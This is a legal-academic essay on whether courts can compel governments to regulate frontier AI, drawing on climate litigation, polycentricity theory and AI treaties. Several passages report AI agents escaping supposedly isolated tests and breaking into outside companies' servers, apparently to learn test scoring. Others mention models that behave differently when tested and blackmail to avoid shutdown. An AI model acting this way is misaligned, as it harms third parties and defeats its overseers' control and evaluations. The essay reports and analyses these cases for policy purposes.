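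If most voters do want rules, lobbying helps explain why legislatures have been slow to pass them. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the draft AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk. The final law did not classify them that way, but it imposed separate duties on them. In August 2025 American technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Companies are trying hard to influence the outcome, which is legal, but this evidence does not show that they have succeeded. Waldron allows that going to court may be more respectable when other channels of political change are blocked. The state laws and the Senate vote suggest that those channels remain open in the United States, though heavily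 contested.

The argument about people who cannot vote applies differently to AI than to climate change. Much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on later generations, but an AI-assisted attack in the next few years would also harm today's voters. They have a reason to demand protection for themselves, so the bias towards the present is weaker. Foreigners have a stronger complaint, because most people who would suffer from a failure in an American or Chinese system cannot vote in either country. Suing their own government would only partly address that complaint, since that government may have little control over the developer.

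On balance, the democratic objection is weaker where no legislature has decided, but only when the court is asked for something modest. A court that tells a government to examine the risk, publish its reasons and put a decision to parliament does not override any choice by voters, and it may give them their first real chance to make one. The objection is stronger against a court that sets the level of safety itself. States had agreed on a goal for warming before the climate cases began, but there is no comparable agreement on how much risk from AI is acceptable. A legislature that debated the question and voted against binding rules would have a much better defence than one that had never debated it. That might disappoint the association, and some governments would hold a token debate to protect themselves. Even then, each member would have to vote on the record, and voters could remove those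 they disagreed with.

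## Judicial competence with scientific evidence and wide-ranging policy

When parliament has never voted on a risk, a judge who intervenes overrides no vote, but may still lack expertise in virology or economics. Critics who doubt the competence of courts usually make two complaints together. They say that judges trained in law cannot tell which of two disagreeing scientists is right, and that a judge hears only two parties, even though an order in favour of one can shift costs to people who were not in court. Answering one complaint may not answer the other. An epidemiologist can explain to a judge how heatwaves kill, but cannot speak for the lorry driver who will pay more for diesel if the claimants win.

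The High Court of New Zealand made the complaint about effects in *Smith v Fonterra*, a campaigner's suit against some of the country's largest emitters, including dairy and meat companies. Eckes and colleagues quote its view that courts are "poorly equipped" to handle a subject with many trade-offs and decisions about who bears the cost. The court feared that judges and parliament would set different net zero targets, leaving the companies unsure which to follow. None of these concerns involved doubt about climate science. New Zealand's Supreme Court restored the whole claim in 2024, so the High Court's view is no longer the final one there. McCormick (2026), in *Monitoring the Judiciary*, also separates the two complaints, listing "administrative domino effects" and specialist expertise as different grounds on which a restrained court defers to the executive.

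### Two museums and a railway crossing

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the complaint about effects its standard form in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He described a woman named Timken who left her paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares" without saying which paintings each should get. A lawyer for one museum told the judge that the two would work it out themselves, but suppose the judge had needed to divide the paintings. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so neither museum can sensibly argue for any painting until it knows where the others are going. Fuller called such a task polycentric because a decision about one part changes what would be sensible for all the others.

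Fuller wanted to keep judges away from such tasks because a court decides on the parties' evidence and arguments, and their chance to persuade it means little if the issue changes with every possible answer. He thought the only suitable methods were direction by a manager who can give orders, like a football coach assigning positions, and bargaining, as the museums did.

The example of the paintings is difficult because each part of the answer depends on the rest. The facts are easy to establish, since anyone can look at the paintings, and only two museums are involved. Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity*, points out that Fuller did not mean factual difficulty when he wrote about complexity.

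Another of his examples is closer to safety regulation. A court holds that a railway was negligent not to build an underpass at a particular crossing. If that crossing is like all the others on the line, the railway now has to build underpasses everywhere. The blasting might kill more people than the underpasses would save compared with ordinary warning signs. The ruling would then do justice to the plaintiff but make the line as a whole more dangerous, and the court would have made it without hearing from any construction workers.

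Climate policy has this structure on a much larger scale. Bookman (2025), in *Uncertainty and Tension in Constitutional Adjudication of Climate Mitigation*, observes that effective cuts have to cover transport, energy, farming and land use, and that they create winners and losers in each. A court can set an overall target, but conflicts appear only once a government chooses the measures, and the court cannot foresee them all. One of Bookman's examples is Germany, whose constitution limits government borrowing. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court required the legislature to set clearer emissions targets for the years after 2030. In November 2023 the court annulled the transfer of 60 billion euros in borrowing authority to the government's climate fund because it broke the debt rules. Both rulings may be legally correct, but the court had called for more climate protection and then took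 away a good part of the money the government had planned to use for it.

### A matter of degree

The usual reply is that judges decide polycentric questions all the time. Jeff King argued this in his 2008 article *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity*, with tax law as his main example. If a judge rules that a business may deduct a certain expense, thousands of other businesses will deduct it too. Some will change their prices, and the treasury will have less to spend on schools. Nobody proposes taking tax appeals away from the courts, even though the schools are not represented at the hearing.

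King, in *Judging Social Rights*, treats polycentricity as one of four reasons for judicial restraint, alongside democratic legitimacy, expertise and flexibility. Together they lead him to incrementalism, in which judges proceed by small steps. This is compatible with Fuller, who wrote that almost every case has polycentric elements and that the hard part is knowing when they have become too significant. Roach (2016), in *Polycentricity and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies*, reads Fuller the same way and suggests that courts can engage cautiously with polycentric problems if they draw on what the legislature and the executive know and let the parties negotiate.

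As a result, a government cannot end a case just by calling the subject complex. It has to identify which consequences of the particular order a judge could not foresee. An Ontario court made a similar point in *Mathur*, a constitutional challenge to the province's climate policy, when it held that complexity does not allow courts to abdicate their duty to review legislation. But that holding addresses only whether courts must decide such cases, and leaves open whether they can decide them well.

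Theil goes further than King, arguing that legislatures and markets also cause unintended harm to people who had no say, and that there is no clear evidence that courts do worse. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in American schools, which formally concerned a few children but changed the law of many states. Hardly anyone now thinks the judges should have stayed out. But *Brown* is a good decision because segregation was wrong and because the states concerned kept Black citizens from voting, as Theil stresses. Its merit does not show that the judges foresaw how it would affect school districts. A claimant could therefore rely on *Brown* only by invoking an equally clear principle, which the mere claim that the state has accepted too much risk does not provide.

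Developing the law in small steps may be too slow when the risk is grave. Fuller thought that courts could handle hidden complications if they read their precedents flexibly and corrected them from case to case. That works for railway crossings, where a mistake causes some deaths and financial losses but another case soon gives courts a chance to correct it. If the danger is an engineered pandemic, a court that waits to learn from experience may act too late. A government could reply that a sweeping order made in ignorance can also do damage that no later case will undo. For AI, it is hard to say in advance which mistake would be worse.

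Roach also discusses queue jumping, a worry from health care litigation, where a patient who sues may get treatment ahead of others who need it more. A ministry might have only a few dozen people who understand frontier AI. If a court requires it to deal with biological weapons first, those people stop working on something else, such as fraud or the safety of AI in hospitals, and the judge will probably never find out what they dropped.

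### Courts compared with the alternatives

Theil observes that legislatures and markets also make mistakes. So even if judges are bad at assessing a technology, one still has to ask who would otherwise assess it and whether that body would do better. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has pressed this question hardest. In *Interpretation and Institutions*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2002) criticized theories of legal interpretation for ignoring how real institutions perform. A theory might be excellent for a perfect judge but harmful in the hands of an ordinary one with too little time and information. They were writing about how to read legal texts, but their method extends easily to risk.

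Vermeule usually favours the executive, which has specialists and can revise its policies without waiting for a lawsuit. His argument is strongest where nobody can put a probability on the outcome. Lawyers and economists call this uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette. A regulator considering a new kind of technology often faces uncertainty, and may have to choose between a policy that limits the damage if things go badly and one that gains more if they go well, with no evidence that settles which to prefer. Vermeule (2015), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that the regulator still has to choose, that even tossing a coin may be rational, and that courts should defer. *Thin Rationality Review*, a later article he co-wrote, adds that the agency "can simply choose how pessimistic or optimistic to be".

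This is a serious problem for the association that sues over frontier AI. If a ministry has looked at the evidence, found it inconclusive and chosen the optimistic policy of waiting, a judge who prefers a pessimistic policy has no better reason for it than the ministry has for waiting. Vermeule does allow courts to check that an agency invested enough in gathering information, because research can turn uncertainty into a risk that can be estimated. But he qualifies even this, since it may be just as uncertain whether more research would be worthwhile.

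But comparing institutions does not always favour the executive. Goradia (2025), in *From First-Best to Least-Worst*, uses the same method to defend strong judicial review of executive action as the least bad arrangement. If we assume that judges are imperfect, we should assume the same of ministries, which are short of staff, depend on industry for information and have reasons to put off unpopular decisions.

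In a case about inaction, whether the government is better placed than a court to assess the risk depends on what the government has done. If an agency with expert staff has studied a danger and decided to wait, Vermeule is right that a court should be very slow to interfere. But when no agency has the task, the court has no superior knowledge to defer to. The judge is still not an expert, but the lack of one is a good reason to require the government to put somebody competent in charge of the question.

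### Experts, consensus reports and reasons

Courts in many countries can supplement judges' knowledge by appointing their own experts. The Strasbourg Court's rules also let it hear such experts, though it rarely does. Court-appointed experts helped in American litigation over silicone breast implants, where thousands of women blamed the implants for diseases of the immune system and the parties' paid witnesses contradicted each other. In 1996 the federal judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to review the research. About two years later, they reported that the studies did not show that implants caused these diseases.

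The panel succeeded because researchers had already compared the health of many women with and without implants. Appointed experts can correct for bias in paid testimony and explain a method that a judge does not understand, but they cannot supply evidence that does not exist. If a field is divided, the choice of experts may also decide the case, because a judge who appoints three people worried about losing control of AI will get a different report from one who appoints three sceptics.

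Judges in climate cases have mostly had the easier option of relying on a consensus report. When Sarah Thomson, a law student, challenged New Zealand's emissions target, Justice Jillian Mallon said that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave courts a factual basis for their decisions, while the choice of policy belonged to the government. Seghers (2024), in *Scientific complexity and judicial legitimacy*, argues that the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment is legitimate because the science behind it is robust.

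Kinander (2026), in *Cyclopes on the Bench*, separates epistemic authority, the standing to say what is true, from political authority, the standing to decide what people must do about it. The IPCC can tell a judge how much more carbon dioxide is compatible with a given temperature, but it has no special standing to say how much of that amount Switzerland may emit. Seghers's forecast shows why the distinction matters. Relying on the IPCC and the International Energy Agency, Seghers found it difficult to imagine in 2024 that the European Court of Human Rights would accept new Norwegian oil exploration as within the state's discretion. In *Greenpeace Nordic* the Court found no violation, without disputing the science. Part of the difficulty, as Seghers had identified, was whether a country should count emissions from oil burned abroad when the other country already counts them, which is not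 a question physics can answer.

Courts can also leave the science to the government and review its reasons, as the Irish Supreme Court did with the national climate plan. The US Supreme Court did the same with a technical safety rule in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court did not try to estimate how many lives the rule would save. It sent the decision back because the agency had given no reason for failing to consider requiring airbags alone.

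Reviewing the government's reasons suits a judge's training. It also helps with the complaint about effects, because the government remains free to choose the measure. But an official can win by writing careful reasons for a bad decision, and a nervous agency may commission studies for years, delaying the decisions that review was meant to improve. If a government has never made a decision about a risk, there are no reasons to examine, though a judge can still ask why it never considered the risk.

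### What a judge would read about climate and about AI

IPCC reports carry weight in court partly because of their science and partly because governments approve their summaries line by line. A state that contests those findings is disowning a text that its own delegates accepted, which helps explain why Switzerland and the governments that supported it did not contest them.

The nearest counterpart for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. But the writers controlled the content and governments did not approve it line by line, so a minister could truthfully tell a court that the report is not the government's view.

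The report would still help the association. It records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. A judge could hardly call that danger imaginary when the companies had spent money guarding against it. The report also finds that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. This description is fair, but the state could cite the first risk and the association the second. Judges in climate cases could rely on the IPCC reports for an agreed finding that the harm was happening and what caused it, but for several of the gravest AI risks, the most authoritative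 report available records disagreement among experts.

Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI specialist put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. Both figures predate today's systems, so a court should not treat either as current.

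A judge should not average these numbers or pick one, because they are considered opinions about an event that has never happened, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. But even the lower figure is about one chance in 260, and no authority would license a power station that carried that risk. The association could therefore argue that everyone in this disagreement should want the government to investigate. A government lawyer would answer that a number proves little without an account of how the harm would happen, much as the German court held in the CERN case. I think a careful judge would accept both points.

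Tests of what AI models can do look more like ordinary evidence, but they are hard to interpret. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio found that a leading model answered practical laboratory questions better than most of the virologists tested. That does not establish that an amateur with the model's help could grow a virus, because laboratory work also depends on equipment and manual skill. A reassuring result is also uncertain, because a different prompt or better tools might have revealed an ability that the testers missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over, a problem that does not arise when measuring temperature.

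The developers also hold much of the evidence. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and states publish inventories of their emissions. But a developer controls its internal test results, the logs of what its agents did and the details of its safeguards, and outsiders see only what it publishes or what a law makes it report. Switzerland could have calculated the carbon budget that the Strasbourg Court found missing, but a government with no power to demand test results could honestly say that it has nothing to produce.

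This gap gives the association the factual argument that a court could most easily assess. A judge can find out whether any public body has the power to make a developer hand over safety results, and whether anyone qualified reads them, without taking a view on loss of control. In the United Kingdom, for example, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. A state that cannot see most of the relevant research would struggle to meet even the lenient test from the German phone-mast case.

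### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, a government could also say that AI systems escaping their operators' control was only hypothetical. That became much harder in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed further incidents in September.

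In these incidents, agents exceeded what their operators had authorised, got past the barriers around them and interfered with strangers' property. A claimant who must explain how a disaster could come about can now cite these events as documented examples of the early steps. Under the Strasbourg Court's case law on the right to life, a state's duty to act often depends on what the authorities knew or ought to have known. The reports were public, so a government would find it harder to claim that it did not know about them.

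The incidents are much weaker evidence of catastrophe. The harm was to computer systems, not people, and the companies stopped the agents. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which is far from seeking lasting control over anything. People who fear AI catastrophe answer that they predicted a system would do serious damage in pursuit of a trivial goal, and that a more capable one might be harder to stop. Sceptics can point out that engineers found the problem and contained it. The incidents cannot settle this dispute because both sides accept what happened and disagree about what later systems will do.

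A judge cannot tell from the reported incidents how often AI agents act without authorisation, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests ran without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed. The incidents are also not evidence of whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, which is a separate allegation and needs its own proof. A court could reasonably find that AI agents have acted without authorisation and may do so again, and that the state should have a way of dealing with it, without deciding whether AI could end civilisation.

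### Few developers, many consequences

The objection that court rulings would have wide-ranging effects at first seems weaker for AI than for climate change. Emissions come from nearly every car, farm and boiler in a country, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, because training takes enormous computing power. A rule requiring them to test models before release would apply directly to these well-funded companies, and most people would not have to change how they heat their homes or travel to work.

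But the Timken will was polycentric even though it concerned only two museums. Having few regulated companies makes a rule easier to enforce and allows a court to hear from all of them, but it does not make the rule's consequences easy to trace, because those companies supply models to a great many hospitals, schools and businesses. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and a rule aimed at a few firms then does not reach everyone who can run or alter those models.

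Fuller compared a polycentric problem to a spider web, in which pulling twice as hard on one strand may snap a weaker one rather than double the tension throughout. Suppose a court required two weeks of independent testing before a release. Developers would probably comply and pass on a modest cost. If the court required six months, some might stop offering their newest models in that country. Hospitals that rely on those models to find flaws in their own software would then lose access, while criminals elsewhere would keep it. The longer period might still be right, but a judge who hears only from the association and the government is badly placed to know how long a delay would cause developers to withdraw.

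Competition between states complicates AI regulation more than climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions alone may lose some industry to its neighbours, but any net reduction in global emissions still helps. With AI, experts disagree about whether one country's rules would reduce or increase the danger. It could grow if the rules slow a careful developer and a careless one abroad takes the lead. Companies have an interest in exaggerating this argument, and it applies mainly to the few states that host leading developers, above all the United States and China. A small European state that regulates what companies sell on its territory is unlikely to change who leads. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could make the argument more convincingly.

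National security is likely to make judges even more cautious, and McCormick lists it among the usual grounds for deferring to the executive. A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to both a country's intelligence services and its enemies, and the government may refuse to discuss in open court what it knows about either use. The association would then be arguing against evidence it could not see. Climate claimants rarely face this problem, because a ministry has little reason to keep its emissions figures secret.

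These concerns count more or less against the association depending on what it asks for. The declaration it requests, that some binding framework must exist, would let the government choose between two weeks and six months, and consult the hospitals and the intelligence services first. Asking for a power to collect test results would disturb even less, though companies would object to sharing trade secrets. An order to keep a particular model off the market would involve nearly every consequence Fuller worried about, and the judge would have to weigh them on evidence largely from the developer.

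## Where the legal standard would come from

A judge cannot find that the government has done too little about a dangerous AI model without knowing how much the law requires, even if she knows exactly how dangerous the model is. If a permit limits a factory to ten grams of mercury a day and an inspector measures twelve, the factory has broken the limit. If no limit exists and a judge decides that twelve grams is too much, critics say she has made a rule while claiming to apply one. The owner also learns the rule only after losing the case, and a government accused of inaction could object that it, too, was held to a rule it had no way to know in advance.

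Judges sometimes set standards that nobody has agreed on. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though tugs did not generally carry them. But the case concerned a particular loss that a cheap device would have prevented, and Congress could have changed the rule afterwards. A national parliament cannot overrule the Strasbourg Court's reading of the Convention, so the objection is stronger against that court than against one deciding an ordinary claim for damages.

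### From a temperature goal to a Swiss target

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court answered much of this objection by starting from commitments that governments had already made (§§ 543 and 546). The reasoning from those commitments to a national target has four steps:

1. In the Paris Agreement, states agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.
2. Scientists calculate how much carbon dioxide humanity can still emit before it misses that goal.
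3. Each country takes a share of that amount.
4. National law sets targets that keep the country's emissions within its share until they reach net zero.

In December 2021 Switzerland also promised the other parties to the Paris Agreement that it would cut emissions to at least 50% below their 1990 level by 2030. But Swiss law had no target for 2025 to 2030, and the newer Climate Act left the government to propose concrete measures "in good time". The Court had difficulty accepting that this was enough, given the urgency (§ 567). It could identify these gaps by comparing Switzerland's promises with its statutes.

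No treaty divides the remaining emissions among countries, however, and the carbon budget in § 569 of the judgment shows how much depends on the division. According to the IPCC, from the start of 2020 humanity could emit about 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, or 300 billion tonnes for an 83% chance. Switzerland had about 8.6 million of the world's 7.8 billion people, or 0.11%. Equal shares per person would therefore give Switzerland 0.44 billion tonnes for the 67% chance and 0.33 billion for the 83% chance, the figures that the applicant association supplied and the European Court of Human Rights recorded.

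The association then assumed that Switzerland would cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 34% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. If the starting point is 1990, when the country emitted about 44 million tonnes, emissions would be about 29 million tonnes in 2030 and 11 million in 2040. They were about 35 million in 2020. With a steady decline between those dates, the running total develops as follows:

| End of year | Swiss emissions since the start of 2020 (billion tonnes) |
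|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.32 |
| 2030 | 0.35 |
| 2033 | 0.43 |
| 2034 | 0.45 |

The smaller share therefore runs out in 2030 and the larger in 2034, the years given in the judgment. If emissions then fell steadily to zero by 2050, Switzerland would have emitted about a third more than the larger share.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on dividing the budget equally by population from 2020, and climate science cannot establish whether that division is fair. If the equal shares started in 1990, when governments already knew about the problem, the total to divide would be 1,400 billion tonnes, including the roughly 1,000 billion emitted between 1990 and 2019. Switzerland's 0.11% share would be about 1.5 billion tonnes. It had already used about 1.3 billion of that by the end of 2019, and at its planned pace it would use up the rest around 2027. Switzerland could argue for a larger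 share on other grounds, for example that its remaining cuts are expensive because its electricity already comes mostly from hydropower and nuclear plants.

The choice between a 67% and an 83% chance of meeting the Paris Agreement's goal is also political, and it moves the date by four years. Even in climate law, states agreed on a goal but not on how much risk of missing it they would accept.

The Court did not have to settle either question. It recorded that Switzerland's plans exceeded "even" an equal share per person, which suggests that it considered equal shares generous to a rich country. But it based its finding in §§ 572–573 on Switzerland's failure to quantify its emissions limit. The judgment is therefore a good answer to the objection on whether a state must have a budget, but a much weaker one on how big the budget should be. If Switzerland published a budget based on a principle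 that favoured it, judges would have only general guidance for reviewing it, such as the idea in § 571 that states should act equitably and according to their capabilities.

### What states have accepted about AI

An equivalent argument about AI would need an agreed outcome to start from. The closest is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The declaration would help an association suing its government over frontier AI prove that the government knew of the danger. But it sets no level of safety comparable to the 1.5°C limit on warming, and scientists have no formula for turning such a level into rules for developers. The Strasbourg Court narrowed states' margin of appreciation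 over climate aims partly because of their shared commitments, so it would probably leave governments much more discretion over AI.

The EU AI Act is the best candidate for a standard because it is binding law. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

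A court could easily check whether a model is above the computing threshold or whether a developer has reported an incident. Deciding whether the developer has reduced the risks enough would be much harder, because the Act does not specify how much risk may remain. The code of practice that the European Commission endorsed in 2025 adds considerable detail, but companies that follow it set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. The Act's outright bans do not help either because, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out, they cover particular uses, such as social scoring, rather than a model's capabilities.

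The Act also makes it hard to find the right defendant. The Commission, not the member states, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so the association could hardly blame Germany for lax enforcement. It also could not sue the Commission in the Strasbourg court, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. In the United Kingdom and Switzerland, the Act is only evidence of what a neighbouring legislature thought reasonable.

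Those two countries have signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires parties to adjust their measures to the severity and probability of the harm (Council of Europe, 2024). This helps the association, which fears harm of the greatest severity, but the treaty provides no way to compare a severe, improbable harm with a mild, common one. Article 16(4), one of the more specific provisions, requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. A court could find out whether a government had made that assessment, but the treaty does not specify what conclusion the government should reach.

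The treaty is also not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Strasbourg Court might still consider the treaty, because it has used treaties that the respondent state had not ratified as an aid to interpretation, as in the trade union case *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). But an unratified treaty is weak evidence that a state has accepted a specific duty, especially when the treaty leaves so much open.

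The treaty also has large exclusions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes the security exclusion as a blanket exemption. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the treaty's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raise serious questions about legal certainty and enforcement. Governments can describe much of what worries the association, including biological weapons and attacks on power grids, as a matter of national security. Parties must still respect human-rights law when they rely on the security exclusion, as the European Commission (2025) noted in its proposal to join the treaty, but the association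 would then be relying on the European Convention again.

The treaty also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a security test. The exception matters more now because a developer can no longer easily claim that its tests affect no one else.

Each party may also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies, which develop most frontier AI, or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway has promised to apply the principles. The EU has declared that it will apply them through the AI Act, so under the treaty its member states still depend on a law that does not define how much risk is acceptable.

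### What companies and governments have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A promise to stop at a defined threshold is closer to a climate target than anything in the AI Act. But each company sets its own thresholds, and states did not make the promise.

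At the same summit, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, also said they would work towards identifying thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, ended without any agreed thresholds. The association could cite the Seoul statement to show that governments thought thresholds were necessary, but a government could respond that they had not agreed on any in Paris.

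Some developers' own thresholds are fairly detailed. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework places a model in its "High" category for biology if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A court could ask experts whether a model meets that description, although they might disagree about what counts as meaningful. The court could also check whether the company had introduced the safeguards its framework required.

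But a company can change its own framework. The same OpenAI document allows the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That may be a sensible business policy, but a legal minimum that falls when a competitor behaves badly would offer little protection. A strict company's thresholds could also burden the public if courts treated them as every state's duty. Courts could best use company frameworks as evidence of what is feasible. If several developers already test for a danger, a government cannot easily argue that requiring such tests would be impossible.

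A legislature can make these promises enforceable. California's SB 53, for example, provides for penalties for large developers that do not follow their published safety frameworks. Under such a law, companies must keep their promises but still decide what to promise. The association could use the law against a government that failed to enforce it, but not to prove that the promises should have been stricter.

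The last candidate is the government's own policy, which worked well for the claimants in KlimaSeniorinnen because Switzerland's 2009 assessment contained figures. The British government wrote in February 2024 that AI would eventually require legislation in every country, once understanding of the risks had matured. That admission helps the association, but no judge can measure when understanding has matured. The Swiss government was more specific when it decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty and to have a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026. A judge could tell whether it had met that deadline, but meeting it requires only a draft, however strict or lenient the law will be.

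National courts are also reluctant to enforce promises to legislate. English judges can sometimes hold a public body to its published policy, for example when an official ignores it in deciding a person's case. But in *Wheeler* (2008), a voter tried to make the government hold a referendum that ministers had promised on an EU treaty, and the High Court treated the matter as one for Parliament. A policy statement is therefore more useful as evidence in Strasbourg of what a government knew and thought necessary than as an enforceable promise in a national court.

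### Precaution and the right to life

The fullest argument that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI does not depend on any of these texts. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive it from the precautionary principle and the right to life. The precautionary principle holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. States adopted this wording for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The argument runs as follows:

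1. The precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to areas such as public health, and it is now a general principle of international law.
2. It requires states to act with due diligence as soon as there are plausible signs of a grave danger, and does not merely permit them to act.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats whose probability is uncertain.
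4. Many AI experts consider human extinction a real possibility, so the danger is plausible and irreversible even though they disagree about how likely it is.
5. States must therefore keep assessing the danger and adopt laws and administrative arrangements to reduce it.

The article's own footnotes give reasons to doubt that precaution is a general principle of law. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and at least one specialist confines it to the environment. An international tribunal did connect precaution with due diligence in 2011, but that case concerned seabed mining, where environmental treaties and regulations already applied. If the right to life already covers uncertain threats, however, the association's argument works in human-rights courts without a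 general principle of precaution.

Druzin and colleagues have better support on the right to life, but some of their examples are less helpful than they appear. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers that rising seas might cause in 10 to 15 years. The Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act and was already building sea walls. The decision supports the view that a state can have duties before a danger is imminent, but it also suggests that fairly modest measures can satisfy those duties while the danger is still some years away.

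The European cases concern more familiar hazards than AI. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside a poor district of Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities about the gas. The timing was unpredictable, but how such an explosion could happen was well understood. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), about a gold mine that used cyanide, is closer to AI because the Court relied on the precautionary principle and criticised the state for not assessing the risks properly. But the Court decided it under Article 8, after an accident at the mine, so the case gives less direct support for a duty to prevent deaths from something that has never happened.

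Critics of precaution object that regulation can also do harm. If AI could speed up the discovery of medicines, a rule that delays it might lead to deaths, and precaution could then justify either adopting or rejecting the rule. Druzin and colleagues answer by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and well-known critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign a probability, and would choose the cheapest measures that achieve the necessary protection. This is a fair answer to people who want to ignore extinction risk. But his principle does not settle how much protection is necessary, which a regulator must decide before comparing the cost of two measures.

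The argument therefore produces a duty to act, but only a rough standard for judging whether a state has done enough. Druzin and colleagues take the content of the duty from the Strasbourg cases on dangerous activities. The state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and must make those responsible take practical measures to protect people. A court could use this as a checklist of subjects for the law to cover, but not to decide whether a developer should test a model for two weeks or six months. Druzin and colleagues leave the specific forms of regulation to later research.

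One version of the precautionary principle would go much further and make developers prove that a model is safe before they release it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, because developers hold most of the information, but they admit that it does not yet have enough international support. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal of the burden of proof. If developers had to understand every potential adverse effect before release, as the article proposes, they probably could not release any powerful model. A legislature might choose to ban such models, but a court that found this requirement in the right to life would be doing what critics of *KlimaSeniorinnen* complained about.

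### The call for red lines

An international agreement on what AI systems must never do would give judges much of the legal standard they lack. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for such an agreement in a speech on 7 September 2026 (Türk, 2026, *HRC 63*). He asked countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines", with independent verification. He said an AI system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off.

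Türk's examples are more concrete than most of the language in the AI treaty. Investigators can establish from computer logs whether an agent left its test environment, so a judge would not have to estimate the probability of extinction. But an escape may show only that the barrier was weak, and a stronger barrier might contain a much more dangerous model. A rule based on escapes would also apply only after a system had got out. It would work better as a trigger for an investigation or a pause than as a measure of how powerful a model may be.

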